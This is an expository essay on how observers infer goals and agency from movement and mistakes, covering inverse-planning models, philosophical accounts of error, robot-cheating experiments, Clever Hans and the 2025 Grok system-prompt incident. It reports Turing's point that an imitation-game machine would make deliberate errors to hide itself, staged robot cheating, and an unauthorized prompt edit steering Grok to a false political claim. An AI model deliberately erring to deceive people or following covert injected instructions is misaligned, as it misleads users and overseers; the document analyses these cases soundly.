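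Viewers seem to have chosen the kind of goal that suited the evidence. Baker and colleagues calculated how probable the paths were under each model, without using the viewers' answers. The paths were most probable under M2 in the first two experiments and under M3 in the third, and these were also the models that best matched the viewers' answers.

### Turning back because of what one sees

People can also turn back without wanting anything new. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a hungry student who leaves his office to find lunch. He walks past a Korean food truck and around a building, sees a Lebanese truck parked on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he had wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building.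 He changed his plan because he learned that the truck was not there, while his food preferences stayed the same.

The 2009 models cannot represent this, because they assume that the agent knows everything about its surroundings. Under M2, the only explanation would be that the student first wanted Lebanese food and then changed his mind. The 2017 model infers beliefs and desires together. Over 73 scenarios, its predictions correlated at 0.91 with viewers' judgments of what the student wanted and at 0.78 with their judgments of what he had believed. For a version that left out false beliefs, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs.

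A simple rule based on the direction of movement predicted the belief judgments just as well (0.77) but the desire judgments less well (0.62). The case for the full model therefore rests on its predicting both well. Baker and colleagues left out five scenarios in which the behaviour made no sense for a rational agent, so this comparison does not show how people interpret a turn that they cannot explain rationally.

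### Asking whether it is an agent at all

In all three of their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues told participants that the circles were members of an intelligent alien species. The results therefore show which goals people attribute to something they already take to be an agent. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this, and they sketch a model, left for later work, that would also compare intentional and inanimate explanations of a movement.

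Outside the laboratory, people do not always look for a goal, even in other people. A customer whose barista asks "do you want milk with that?" seldom wonders about the beliefs and desires behind the question. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Ullman and Bass (2024) showed participants 90 short videos and found that they could quickly judge whether someone was acting automatically, and that their judgments largely agreed. Standard inverse planning does not account for this judgment, because it is based on the assumption that there is a goal to find.

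Orseau and colleagues do not assume this, since their method weighs agents against devices. Each side is a mixture, meaning a weighted average over many specific descriptions, because the observer does not know which agent or which device the object might be. They give the two mixtures equal prior probability, so that

P(agent | path) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>),

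where each *M* is the probability that a mixture gives to the path.

In the grid world, a rule determines a device's next move from the kind of square ahead and the device's last move. For example, one rule is to turn when there is a wall ahead and otherwise keep going. With six kinds of square and four possible moves, there are 24 situations. A rule assigns one of the four moves to each situation, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. Devices can also deviate from their rules at random.

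An agent, by contrast, has the goal of reaching one of four coloured balloons. It makes the best move towards its balloon most of the time, and some other move with probability *ε*, the counterpart of a low *β*. The agent mixture averages over the balloons and the possible values of *ε*.

Orseau and colleagues let agents change their goals by using a switching prior, a technique borrowed from data compression. At step *t*, the agent has a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) of switching to a different goal, which is 1 in 11 at the tenth step and 1 in 101 at the hundredth. Baker and colleagues' *γ*, by contrast, stays the same however long the agent has been moving.

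### The same path with and without a change of goal

The table lists negative log likelihoods. Each is the natural logarithm of the probability that a description gives to the path, with the sign reversed, so a lower number means a better description. If one description's number is lower than another's by 1, it makes the path about 2.7 times as probable.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
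| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Changing balloons, if agents keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changing balloons, if agents can switch | 64.5 | 30.3 |

The last two rows are for the path that seems to head for one balloon and then goes to another. If agents can have only one goal, the device description scores 27.7 higher, which with equal priors means odds of about a trillion to one that the object is a device. If agents can switch goals, the agent description scores 34.2 higher, which means odds of about 700 trillion to one that the object is an agent. The path is the same in both rows, and the result reverses only because the observer allows that an agent might change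 its goal.

After 20 steps, a switch to one of the four balloons adds about 4.4 to the agent's score (ln 21 + ln 4), much less than the 62 that switching saves on this path. But if an object changed balloons every three steps, the switches would add about 1.5 per step, whereas predicting a random move in one of four directions adds only 1.4. Treating the object as an agent would then be no better than guessing its moves at random. This is why Orseau and colleagues say that something can switch goals and still count as an agent as long as it does so rarely.

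The calculation could also detect a change of goal before it could identify the new goal. After the object turned away from its first balloon, several others remained possible, and the green balloon became clearly the most likely goal only after the object had passed the entrance to a corridor.

When the object circles, the odds favour a device by hundreds of millions to one, because circling is easy to describe as a reaction to the last move and hard to describe as a way of reaching any balloon. More surprisingly, the slow route favours an agent by about 100,000 to one, while the direct route to a different balloon does so by less than 1,000 to one. Each wasted move makes the agent description less probable, but Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon on the slow route is hard to reach, so getting there at all is strong evidence of an agent and outweighs the poor route.

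Giving each direction an equal chance at every step would score 138.6 on the random path, better than either description. The device description's small advantage over the other therefore gives no real support to the idea that the object follows a rule.

### A short list of goals and rules

These odds apply only to the descriptions Orseau and colleagues included. None of their four goals was to run in circles or to stay clear of walls, though they admit that one might be tempted to say the wall-following object "wants to avoid walls". If the list included every possible goal, one of them would be to follow exactly the path the object took, so anything could pass for a perfect agent. They propose giving complicated goals a lower prior probability to deal with this, but did not need to do so in their experiments.

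The devices are just as limited. They store only their last move, so none of them could be a toy programmed to go to one balloon and then to another. Such a toy would produce exactly the goal-switching path, and the method would classify it as an agent. The figure of 700 trillion to one is evidence only against a particular set of very simple automata, and an observer who could imagine more capable ones should be much less confident.

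Other researchers question whether the choice should be between two classes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) examines the extent to which a system can be seen as pursuing a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional and notes that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. On that view, observers can use the calculation to find which description is more useful to them, but not to determine what the object is.

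We also don't know whether people judge these paths in the same way. Orseau and colleagues did not test human viewers, though they say that doing so would be informative. *Mental inference*, by Burger and Jara-Ettinger, comes closer to answering this question by treating the attribution of a mind as a choice between models. Viewers in that study could accurately infer the mental capacities of moving shapes from a few seconds of video, but they were judging what kind of mind each shape had, not whether it had one.

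The test settings are also very simple. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, similarly criticize inverse planning in general for mostly treating agents as points on a grid. Their model gives the agent a body and simulates the physics of the objects around it. It matched human judgments about stacking blocks and crossing obstacle courses better than the alternatives they tried. Modeling the body matters for the woman in the street, whose posture might show that she had forgotten something, but less for Chvykov's point, which has no body.

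Baker and colleagues' 2009 models and Orseau and colleagues' method have a more serious problem with Chvykov's case because they treat errors as independent random slips. Chvykov's point took several wrong steps in a row because it was following a bad plan, a possibility neither approach includes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) does explain backtracking in much this way, by limits on how well the agent plans. An observer who can explain wrong steps only as random slips or new goals will tend to mistake a bad plan for a change of goal.

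## Mistakes as evidence for and against agency

When an observer already takes something to be an agent, its errors mostly make its goal harder to infer. Chvykov suspected that errors are also what makes us see an agent in the first place. Some philosophers have argued for a version of this, on the grounds that only something with a goal can get anything wrong. Others think that explaining a thing by its goals stops working when it makes an error.

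### Why an error seems to need a goal

A stone cannot fall incorrectly, because it isn't trying to follow a path. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that does make a mistake. It chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks at the oak. Malcolm thought anyone would say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. The dog's error makes this convincing. A dog barking up the right tree might only be reacting to the cat, but the oak has no cat in it to react to, so it is natural to explain the barking by what the dog thinks.

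Fred Dretske made the ability to be wrong central to his account of how a physical system can represent anything. In *Misrepresentation* (1986), he noted that natural signs lack this ability. Red spots can be a sign of measles, but if a patient's spots turn out to have another cause, they were never a sign of measles, and it would be odd to call them mistaken.

One of Dretske's test cases is a bacterium that carries tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets align it with the earth's field so that it swims north and down, away from surface water, where the oxygen would kill it. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim up to its death. It seems to have made a mistake about where the safe water is. But Dretske pointed out that one could also take the magnets' function to be aligning the bacterium with whatever magnetic field is present. On that description,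 nothing in the bacterium went wrong. He thought more complex creatures leave less room for this ambiguity because they can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones.

Donald Davidson set a stricter condition in *Thought and Talk* (1975), where he argued that a creature cannot have beliefs unless it understands that a belief can be mistaken. He thought that this understanding requires language. On his view, Malcolm's dog has no beliefs, mistaken or otherwise, even though we naturally talk as if it does. Davidson also held that we can identify someone's errors only against a background of beliefs that are mostly true. If a man seems to be wrong about nearly everything to do with cats, he probably isn't talking about cats. So even if error requires a mind, a system that was always wrong would not appear to have one.

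An error also doesn't establish agency by itself, because the standard that makes it an error may belong to someone else. A clock that runs ten minutes slow is wrong only by the standard of the people who use it. To infer an agent, the observer needs some reason to think that the standard is the system's own.

### When an error sends us to the mechanism

When a calculator gives 7 as the sum of 2 and 2, its user checks the battery rather than asking why it wanted 7. This reaction is behind Dennett's claim that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction.

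Dennett later made a related point about people in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), where he described a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter from a customer and gives back 11 cents. The boy has made a mistake, but it is hard to say what he believes. He may think that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that the coins in his hand add up to 13, and perhaps nothing about him settles which. Dennett thought that no set of beliefs would make complete sense of what the boy did. To explain the mistake, one would have to look at how he does sums.

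Everyone still treats the boy as an agent, though. Reasons can't explain the one action he got wrong, but the rest of what he does, such as handing over another two cents when the customer complains, is still easiest to explain by what he wants and knows.

### Turing's two kinds of error

These arguments are mostly about different kinds of error. Alan Turing distinguished them in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in answer to the objection that machines cannot make mistakes. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine do something it was not designed to do. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine's output, once someone attaches a meaning to it, is false. Turing's example is a machine that draws general conclusions from limited evidence. Any method of doing this will sometimes give a false result, even if every part works.

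An error of functioning, or malfunction, leads us to look at the mechanism, as Dennett's account implies. Malcolm's dog makes something more like an error of conclusion. Nothing in the dog is broken, and it goes wrong by relying on a method that usually works. Chvykov's point did not malfunction either, since his program ran exactly as he had written it.

An error of conclusion doesn't prove that the machine has a goal. Turing remarked that a machine might do nothing but type "0 = 1" over and over, which is false only because of what readers take the symbols to mean. Software bugs are also hard to classify in his scheme. The hardware executes the program correctly, but the program doesn't do what its programmers intended, and in that sense it malfunctions.

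Turing also expected people to treat accuracy as a sign of a machine. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. In a sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine built to play the game would make arithmetical errors on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it. The interrogator cannot tell whether an error is deliberate, an honest mistake or the result of a fault.

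### A ball that rolls uphill

Whether an error counts for or against agency depends on how often each kind of thing would make it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an agent after the step = odds before the step × P(step | agent) / P(step | automaton).

The likelihood ratio is the probability that an agent would take a certain wrong step divided by the probability that an automaton would. If the ratio is above 1, the step is evidence for agency.

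If a ball on a slope has a goal, the obvious candidate is the hole below it, so rolling uphill is a mistake. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the ball might be | Chance that it rolls uphill in a given second |
|---|---|
| An ordinary ball | 0.001 |
| A planner that never errs | 0 |
| A planner that sometimes errs | 0.05 |
| A toy with a faulty motor | 0.20 |

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the ball is a planner that sometimes errs, and a 99% chance that it is an ordinary ball. If it rolls uphill for a second, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.001, or 50, and the chance that it is a planner rises to about one in three. Ten seconds of rolling correctly towards the hole would be weak evidence against its being a planner, with a ratio of about 0.6, because an ordinary ball does this even more reliably.

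With other rows of the table, the same step counts against agency. If the observer considers only agents that never err, a single second of rolling uphill rules out an agent. Or suppose the observer knows that half of the automata it could be are toys with faulty motors. An automaton would then roll uphill about 10% of the time, so the ratio is 0.5 and the step halves the odds of an agent. The philosophers' disagreement becomes a question of which agents and automata the observer is comparing. For example, someone who compares Chvykov's point with a prepared animation learns little from a smooth path, because an animation could follow it just as reliably, and more from a stumble.

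An error is also better evidence of an agent when the right step was hard to find. Suppose the planner rolls uphill 30% of the time in places where the best route is hard to judge and 1% of the time elsewhere, while the faulty toy does so 20% of the time everywhere. The planner is then 1.5 times as likely as the toy to take a wrong step in a hard place, but only 0.05 times as likely in an easy one.

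### What viewers make of a bad plan

To reason this way, people need some idea of how agents make mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues built three kinds of mistake into a model and compared its inferences with those of human viewers. One is that the simulated agent may confuse its goal with a similar one. At each step, it has a small chance of swapping a word it wants to spell for a misspelling, or of swapping back.

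The agent may also plan badly. It searches for a limited time, carries out the partial plan and then plans again, so it can use up something it turns out to need later. The search is also partly random. The agent considers possible positions with probabilities proportional to exp(−*f*/*τ*), where *f* is the estimated cost of reaching the goal through that position, and a higher *τ* makes the choice more random. Finally, the agent may do something other than what it planned, which happened 5% of the time in the versions that best matched the viewers.

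In one experiment, 18 people watched an agent move through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one clip, the agent unlocks the first door on the way to the red gem without collecting the other keys, and then gets stuck at the next door. Viewers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, though they could see that it would never get there. The full model gave the same result. In the standard model, which allows only for random slips, the probability of the red gem fell and that of the yellow one rose, because the yellow gem was the only one still within reach without a key.

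In another experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it stacked "paer", viewers thought it was trying to spell "pear". The standard model rated "reap" as more likely, because "reap" takes fewer moves to spell from "paer".

Across all the clips, the full model's inferences correlated with viewers' at 0.87 for the maze and 0.86 for the blocks. But models with only random slips did slightly better on the maze clips in which the agent only slipped, and other models did slightly better on both slips and bad plans in the block clips. Alanqary and colleagues suspect that the bad plans in the block clips were too brief to matter, since the agent could undo them in a move or two and they looked much like slips.

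People could often infer the goal even when they couldn't describe the mistake. At the end, the experimenters asked whether the agent had made a mistake in each of the last two clips. When it had, 81% of answers were correct for the maze and 70% for the blocks, but people correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time. Something similar may have happened to the commenter who saw Chvykov's point as an agent but did not see a mistake.

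These viewers all knew that they were watching an agent with one of a few listed goals, and they earned money for guessing the goal. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people expect an agent to err, but not about how they expect an automaton to err, which the likelihood ratio also depends on.

### A robot that changes its hand

Robots make a better test of both halves, because people are less sure whether to treat them as agents. In *No fair!!* (2010), Elaine Short and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a robot called Nico, which either played fairly, announced that it had won when it had lost, or changed its hand to a winning gesture after seeing its opponent's. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review of research on deceptive robots by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, reports that the participants were 73 university students. The study measured,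 among other things, whether students described the robot's actions with active verbs, which imply intent, or with passive ones.

*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) reports that students attributed more agency to the robot when it cheated than when it played fairly, and more when it changed its hand than when it only announced the wrong winner. The likelihood ratio suggests a reason. A robot with poor vision or a scoring bug could easily name the wrong winner, but a faulty hand would seldom twitch into the one gesture that wins.

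Litoiu and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence that robots trigger a cheating detector in humans*, had a robot change its hand to win, to lose, to tie from a winning position, or to tie from a losing position. People were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it changed its hand to win than in any other condition.

This result fits poorly with Chvykov's hypothesis. If the aim of the game is to win, changing a win to a tie is a mistake and changing a loss to a win is not, yet the robot looked more like an agent when it made the successful change. The robot changed its hand in all four conditions, so the comparison also controls for sudden movement better than Chvykov's clips did. It doesn't show whether a robot that gives up a win looks more or less like an agent than one that never changes its hand.

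Litoiu and colleagues took their result as evidence that people evolved a "cheating detector" to protect them from exploitation. Yasuda and colleagues considered two other explanations. People may look for someone to blame whenever something bad happens to them, in this case losing. Or any breach of a social norm may suggest a mind, because the norm can explain why someone puts litter in a bin but not why they drop it on the ground.

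To test the explanation based on norms, Yasuda and colleagues had 80 people each play 30 rounds against a small humanoid robot, which an operator controlled from outside the room. Depending on the group, the robot responded to its first two losses in the middle ten rounds by changing its hand to win, swearing, insulting the player, or saying that it needed to stretch its hand and then doing so.

The cheating, swearing and insults all provoked more emotion than the stretching. On average, 35% of the words that players spoke to the robot during the game came in the two rounds in which it cheated, compared with 15% for insults, 10% for swearing and 7% for stretching. In their written answers afterwards, players described the cheating robot as an agent more often than the one that stretched its hand. But the difference between cheating and either swearing or insults was not statistically significant.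 With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't settle whether cheating leads people to attribute more agency than swearing or insults do.

Cheating made less difference to people who only watched. Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, analysed ratings from 179 people who each saw two videos of the board game Battleship. In one video, a player moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss. On a seven-point scale of intentionality, this raised the average rating from 5.0 to 5.8 for a human player and from 4.9 to 5.3 for a robot. The robot scored well above the middle of the scale even when it played honestly, so it hardly needed to cheat for viewers to see its play as intentional.

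### Dropping a toy and throwing it away

In *When robots appear to have a mind*, Van der Woerdt and Haselager studied robots that fail, unlike cheating robots, which get what they seem to want. They started from the psychologist Bernard Weiner's theory that we see effort as under a person's control and ability as outside it. For example, we feel sorry for a student who fails a test after studying hard, but we blame one who fails after going out partying.

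Sixty-three people watched seven short scenes in which a robot failed at a task. One group saw failures that looked like a lack of ability. In one scene, the robot tried to put a toy giraffe in a box but dropped it on the way. The other group saw failures that looked like a lack of effort. In their version of that scene, the robot gripped the giraffe properly and then threw it away.

Viewers rated the robot's agency, meaning its control over the situation and its ability to make its own decisions, at 2.1 out of 5 when it lacked ability and 2.8 when it lacked effort. They also blamed it a little more for lack of effort (2.0 against 1.6) and were more disappointed in it, but they were no angrier and no more inclined to put it away. All the agency and blame scores were below the middle of the scale, and in about 35% of all answers viewers flatly denied that the robot had the quality in question.

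A robot that drops the giraffe seems to have malfunctioned, whereas one that throws it away seems to have done what it meant to do, which is an error only to whoever wanted the giraffe in the box. As with the cheating robots, people saw more agency when the behaviour suggested that the robot had a goal of its own. But every scene showed a failure, so we can't tell whether dropping the toy made the robot look less like an agent than succeeding would have.

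Viewers also found the robots that seemed not to try less predictable. When van der Woerdt and Haselager controlled for predictability, the difference in agency became much smaller but remained significant, and the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared. They accept that surprise could explain part of their results.

### A breakdown that nobody planned

In all these experiments, the researchers staged the robot's behaviour. An experiment at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a home-like space for testing robots, produced real breakdowns by accident. In it, 38 people helped a wheeled robot collect cups while the researchers tested whether the way it sped up and slowed down affected what people thought of it. They found no clear effect. But the robot sometimes had trouble working out a route, and it paused while its head tilted up and down. If it still had no route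 after 25 seconds, the software classed it as stuck and made it turn on the spot.

Thirty-one of the 38 participants saw at least one problem of this kind. After each round, they answered an open question about how the robot had handled the task. The question did not mention minds or mistakes. One participant thought the robot had checked its surroundings "very well" before moving, and another thought it was taking more care to be safe. Others thought it was confused, wondered whether it could still sense the room properly, or felt it had "lost control". After the robot turned on the spot, one man found it more confused than the time before, and when the next round went smoothly he found it "more confident".

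The participants had seen similar pauses, but some explained them by a sensible purpose and others by a fault. The participant who felt that the robot was taking longer to make a decision was nearly right, since the software was still calculating a route. The turn on the spot was a recovery routine working as its programmers had designed it, not confusion or a malfunction in itself.

These comments are weaker evidence than ratings would be. The researchers could not tell whether participants really thought the robot was confused or whether they just had no better word for what it did. The problems also occurred too irregularly for the researchers to measure their effect on how people saw the robot.

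### Deep Blue's rook move

In the first game of their 1997 match, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov was beating IBM's computer Deep Blue when it made a rook move that did nothing to help its position. Kasparov won a move later, but the rook move puzzled him. He and his team looked for a reason and concluded that Deep Blue had rejected the more natural move because it had calculated, many moves ahead, that the natural move would also lose.

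Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later gave a different explanation, which Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). A bug had kept the program from choosing a move, so it picked one at random, and Kasparov took the result as a sign of unusual depth.

Kasparov's inference was reasonable given what he knew. Deep Blue had played sensible chess for more than forty moves, and a computer that could look further ahead than any human would sometimes make moves no human could understand. A random move must have seemed much less likely. Because Deep Blue was already losing, its defeat a move later didn't show him that the rook move had been an error.

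## Hidden inputs that the observer cannot see

Kasparov explained Deep Blue's odd rook move by what the program must have calculated. If a grandmaster in another room had been sending it moves, Kasparov could have learned nothing from that move about how far ahead the program could look. But a system can still be the source of its actions when something unseen influences it. People often act on things an onlooker hasn't seen or heard, and their actions are still their own.

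### Three kinds of hidden input

Suppose a system's behaviour *y* depends on the outside influences that an observer can see, *x*, on other outside influences, *h*, and on its internal state, *s*:

*y* = *f*(*x*, *h*, *s*).

A hidden input is one that the observer does not detect and that would change the system's behavior if it alone were changed. The definition needs the second condition because many things the observer does not detect have no effect on the behavior. Radio waves, for example, pass through a dog all day without changing where it goes.

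Imagine a delivery robot that rolls towards a bridge, turns away and takes a longer road. The bridge is closed, so the robot seems to have learned this and planned a detour. Three different hidden inputs could produce the same turn:

- **A steering signal.** A beacon at the junction makes every passing robot turn left. The robot needs no map and no information about the bridge.
- **Information.** The robot receives a traffic bulletin about the closure and works out another route to its destination.
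- **Another agent.** A human operator sees the closure, takes over the controls and drives the robot around it.

These hidden inputs would have different effects if the robot had been going somewhere else. The bulletin would not affect a robot whose destination was on the near side of the river, but the beacon would still turn it. If the operator were steering, the route would depend on where the operator wanted the robot to go.

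Learning about the beacon or the operator therefore removes the reason to credit the robot with the detour, but learning about the bulletin makes the robot look more like an agent pursuing a fixed goal. If the robot moves as steadily as the woman walking to the station in the earlier example, an observer who thinks the bridge is open must treat its turn as a step away from the goal, which has a probability of 0.12, unless its destination has changed. Once the observer knows about the bulletin, the turn is a step along the best remaining route, which has a probability of 0.88.

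A steering signal is evidence against the particular ability the system seemed to show, but not against its being an agent. An instruction from someone else can be hard to classify, because it counts against agency only to the extent that it removes the recipient's choice. A taxi driver who turns around because the passenger asks is still driving, and could have refused.

### The horse that could add

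In 1904, a Berlin horse called Hans seemed able to read, count and do arithmetic. He answered mostly by tapping a front hoof, and his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed the horse had these abilities. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he and his colleagues found the hidden input.

Pfungst first compared how the horse Hans did on questions whose answers the questioner knew and on questions whose answers nobody present knew. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. The two men then told each other their numbers and repeated each sum.

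| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The scores in the middle column had convinced many people, but a horse would do well on those sums whether it was adding or following a signal. Only the last column distinguishes the two explanations, because a horse that could add would still have got most of the sums there right.

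Pfungst then looked for the signal. He fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of view. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort from them doesn't explain the failures.

The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. They did not know they were doing it. Pfungst had unwittingly given the signal himself, and people who watched him work with the horse never noticed it unless they knew what to look for.

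The best evidence came when Pfungst gave the signal on purpose. When he leaned forward without asking anything, the horse, Hans, tapped. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20 taps, Hans tapped 20, and when he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until the 14th tap, Hans tapped 14. These trials also answer the objection that Hans could add but lost confidence when the questioner was unsure, because Pfungst knew the right answers and could still make Hans give wrong ones.

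### A change of mind made by a late signal

Hans sometimes seemed to hesitate or correct himself, and his admirers took this as a sign of thought. Pfungst traced it to the timing of the signal, a movement of the questioner's head. If the head moved just after Hans had started to lift his hoof for another tap, the hoof changed direction in mid-air, and he looked unsure of his answer. If the head moved a little later, while the hoof was coming down, Hans pulled it back before it touched the ground, and he seemed to have noticed that he was about to tap once too often.

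If the signal came later still, Hans made the extra tap and got the answer wrong by one. If it came too early, he left out the last tap. Pfungst concluded that Hans never knew in advance which tap would be the last. Hans did change course when he withdrew his hoof, but he had no answer in mind to revise.

Clever Hans, the horse that answered questions by tapping his hoof, tapped faster the further anyone leaned forward. Questioners leaned further forward when the answer was a large number, so he tapped faster for large numbers. Observers misread this too, as a sign that he knew he had a long way to go.

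### What the horse could still do

The signal explains the arithmetic but not everything Hans did. He responded accurately to head movements too small for most people to see, from up to three and a half metres away. When Pfungst and his colleague Carl Stumpf stood beside him, each thinking of a different number, Hans tapped Pfungst's number in all ten tests. Another time, Stumpf thought of 6 while Pfungst had no number in mind, and Hans tapped 35 times, apparently waiting for Pfungst to move.

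Hans also worked to get the signal. He strained to see around the blinders and tore at his lines when the experimenters tried to tie him. When Pfungst stood further back than usual, Hans moved backwards until he had his normal view. He used different means to get the same result, which is the test William James applied to Romeo and the wall. We can reasonably say that Hans wanted to see the questioner, but not that he knew the sum of 3 and 4.

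Hans's case also shows how hard it is to rule out a hidden input. Von Osten first supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. Hans got 72% of those right. Counting them as tests in which he could not see would have raised his score without visual signals from 24% to 53%. In a calendar test, Hans gave the right day for four dates that the questioner had not worked out, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew the answers.

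### The hand behind the beanbag

Pfungst had to search for an outside cause because Hans looked able to answer by himself. By contrast, when a tennis ball flies over a garden fence, people conclude without an experiment that someone threw it. Infants seem to reason similarly before they are a year old.

Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005), in *Secret Agents*, let 12-month-olds play with a red beanbag so they would know it was inert. The infants then repeatedly watched it fly over a low wall and land on a small stage. The experimenter's hand, in a black glove, stayed out of sight. Afterwards, a bare hand reached onto the stage from either the side the beanbag had come from or the opposite side.

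The infants looked for 8.1 seconds on average when the hand came from the opposite side and 6.1 seconds when it came from the same side. Sixteen of the 20 showed this difference, which suggests that they expected a hand where the beanbag had started. When a toy train rolled out instead, another 20 infants looked equally long whichever side it came from (7.7 and 7.6 seconds), so the first group had not just learned that things come from one side. Ten-month-olds also looked longer when the hand came from the opposite side, even if they had only seen the beanbag lying still and had never held it.

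In the later *Knowing Who Dunnit*, Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007) found that even seven-month-olds used the beanbag's flight to infer where a hand was, but not where a toy block was. So infants do not always treat a moving object that suddenly appears as an agent. If they already think it is inert, they look for an agent elsewhere.

Infants did not seem to expect a hand on either side in particular when the object appeared to move itself. The 2005 experiment replaced the beanbag with a small furry puppet with legs and googly eyes, which first jumped across the stage for 20 seconds. When the puppet later flew over the wall, 16 infants looked for 12.1 seconds at a hand from the opposite side and 14.5 seconds at one from the same side, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

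This part of the evidence is weaker because the contrast between puppet and beanbag was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The puppet also had a face and fur, so the infants may have responded to its appearance rather than its jumping. In *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, Kominsky (2022) attributes the exception to these features, which mark the puppet as something that could propel itself. It is also unclear why a hand counts as a likely cause but a train does not. Possible reasons are that hands are the right shape for throwing, that infants often see them move things, and that infants may regard them as belonging to someone with goals.

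An experimenter moved the puppet from above with black threads that were invisible against the black background. If the infants thought the puppet was moving itself, they overlooked the same kind of hidden agent that they had inferred for the beanbag. An observer's existing beliefs about an object can therefore determine whether they look for an outside cause.

### Grok changes the subject

A chatbot's change of course is harder to explain than a beanbag's or a horse's. On 14 May 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about a campaign to exterminate white farmers. Nolan and Smith (2025) report in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* that when one user asked how often the broadcaster HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then added a paragraph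 about South Africa with no transition. Questions about baseball, software and a video of a small pig got similar replies.

Some people described this in mental terms. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* (2025) reports that a New York Times journalist said the bot "can't stop talking" about the subject. But many users suspected that a person had caused the change. Raw Story describes speculation on X and Bluesky that Musk, who had often made similar claims, had clumsily altered the program. The investor Paul Graham thought the behavior looked like a bug from a recent patch.

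The computer scientist Jen Golbeck tested Grok with a photograph from a dog show and the question "is this true?", and it replied about South Africa. According to Newsday (2025), she noted that Grok kept making nearly identical points almost regardless of what anyone asked, although chatbots normally vary their answers. She inferred that someone had hard-coded the response and made a mistake that caused it to come up far more often than intended, so she attributed the mistake to a person rather than to Grok.

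In the notation above, Golbeck had noticed that *y* no longer depended much on *x*. This is good evidence that something else was determining the answers, but it does not show whether the cause was a hidden input or a change inside the system. The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About 'White Genocide'* (2025) listed several possibilities the next day. Someone might have altered the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation, which users do not normally see. Grok might have picked up the theme from posts on X, which it reads in real time. Or xAI might have trained or modified the model differently, which would make the cause internal.

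### What xAI disclosed

404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes the explanation xAI gave late on 15 May. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated the company's policies. xAI did not say who had made the change, but it promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

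If this is right, the people who suspected a deliberate change were correct, and they were also right that the political subject came from a person and not from Grok. The disclosure neither confirmed nor ruled out the more specific suspicion that Musk was responsible. It also did not show whether the person wanted Grok to raise the subject everywhere, because a change meant only for questions about South Africa could have spread to other replies.

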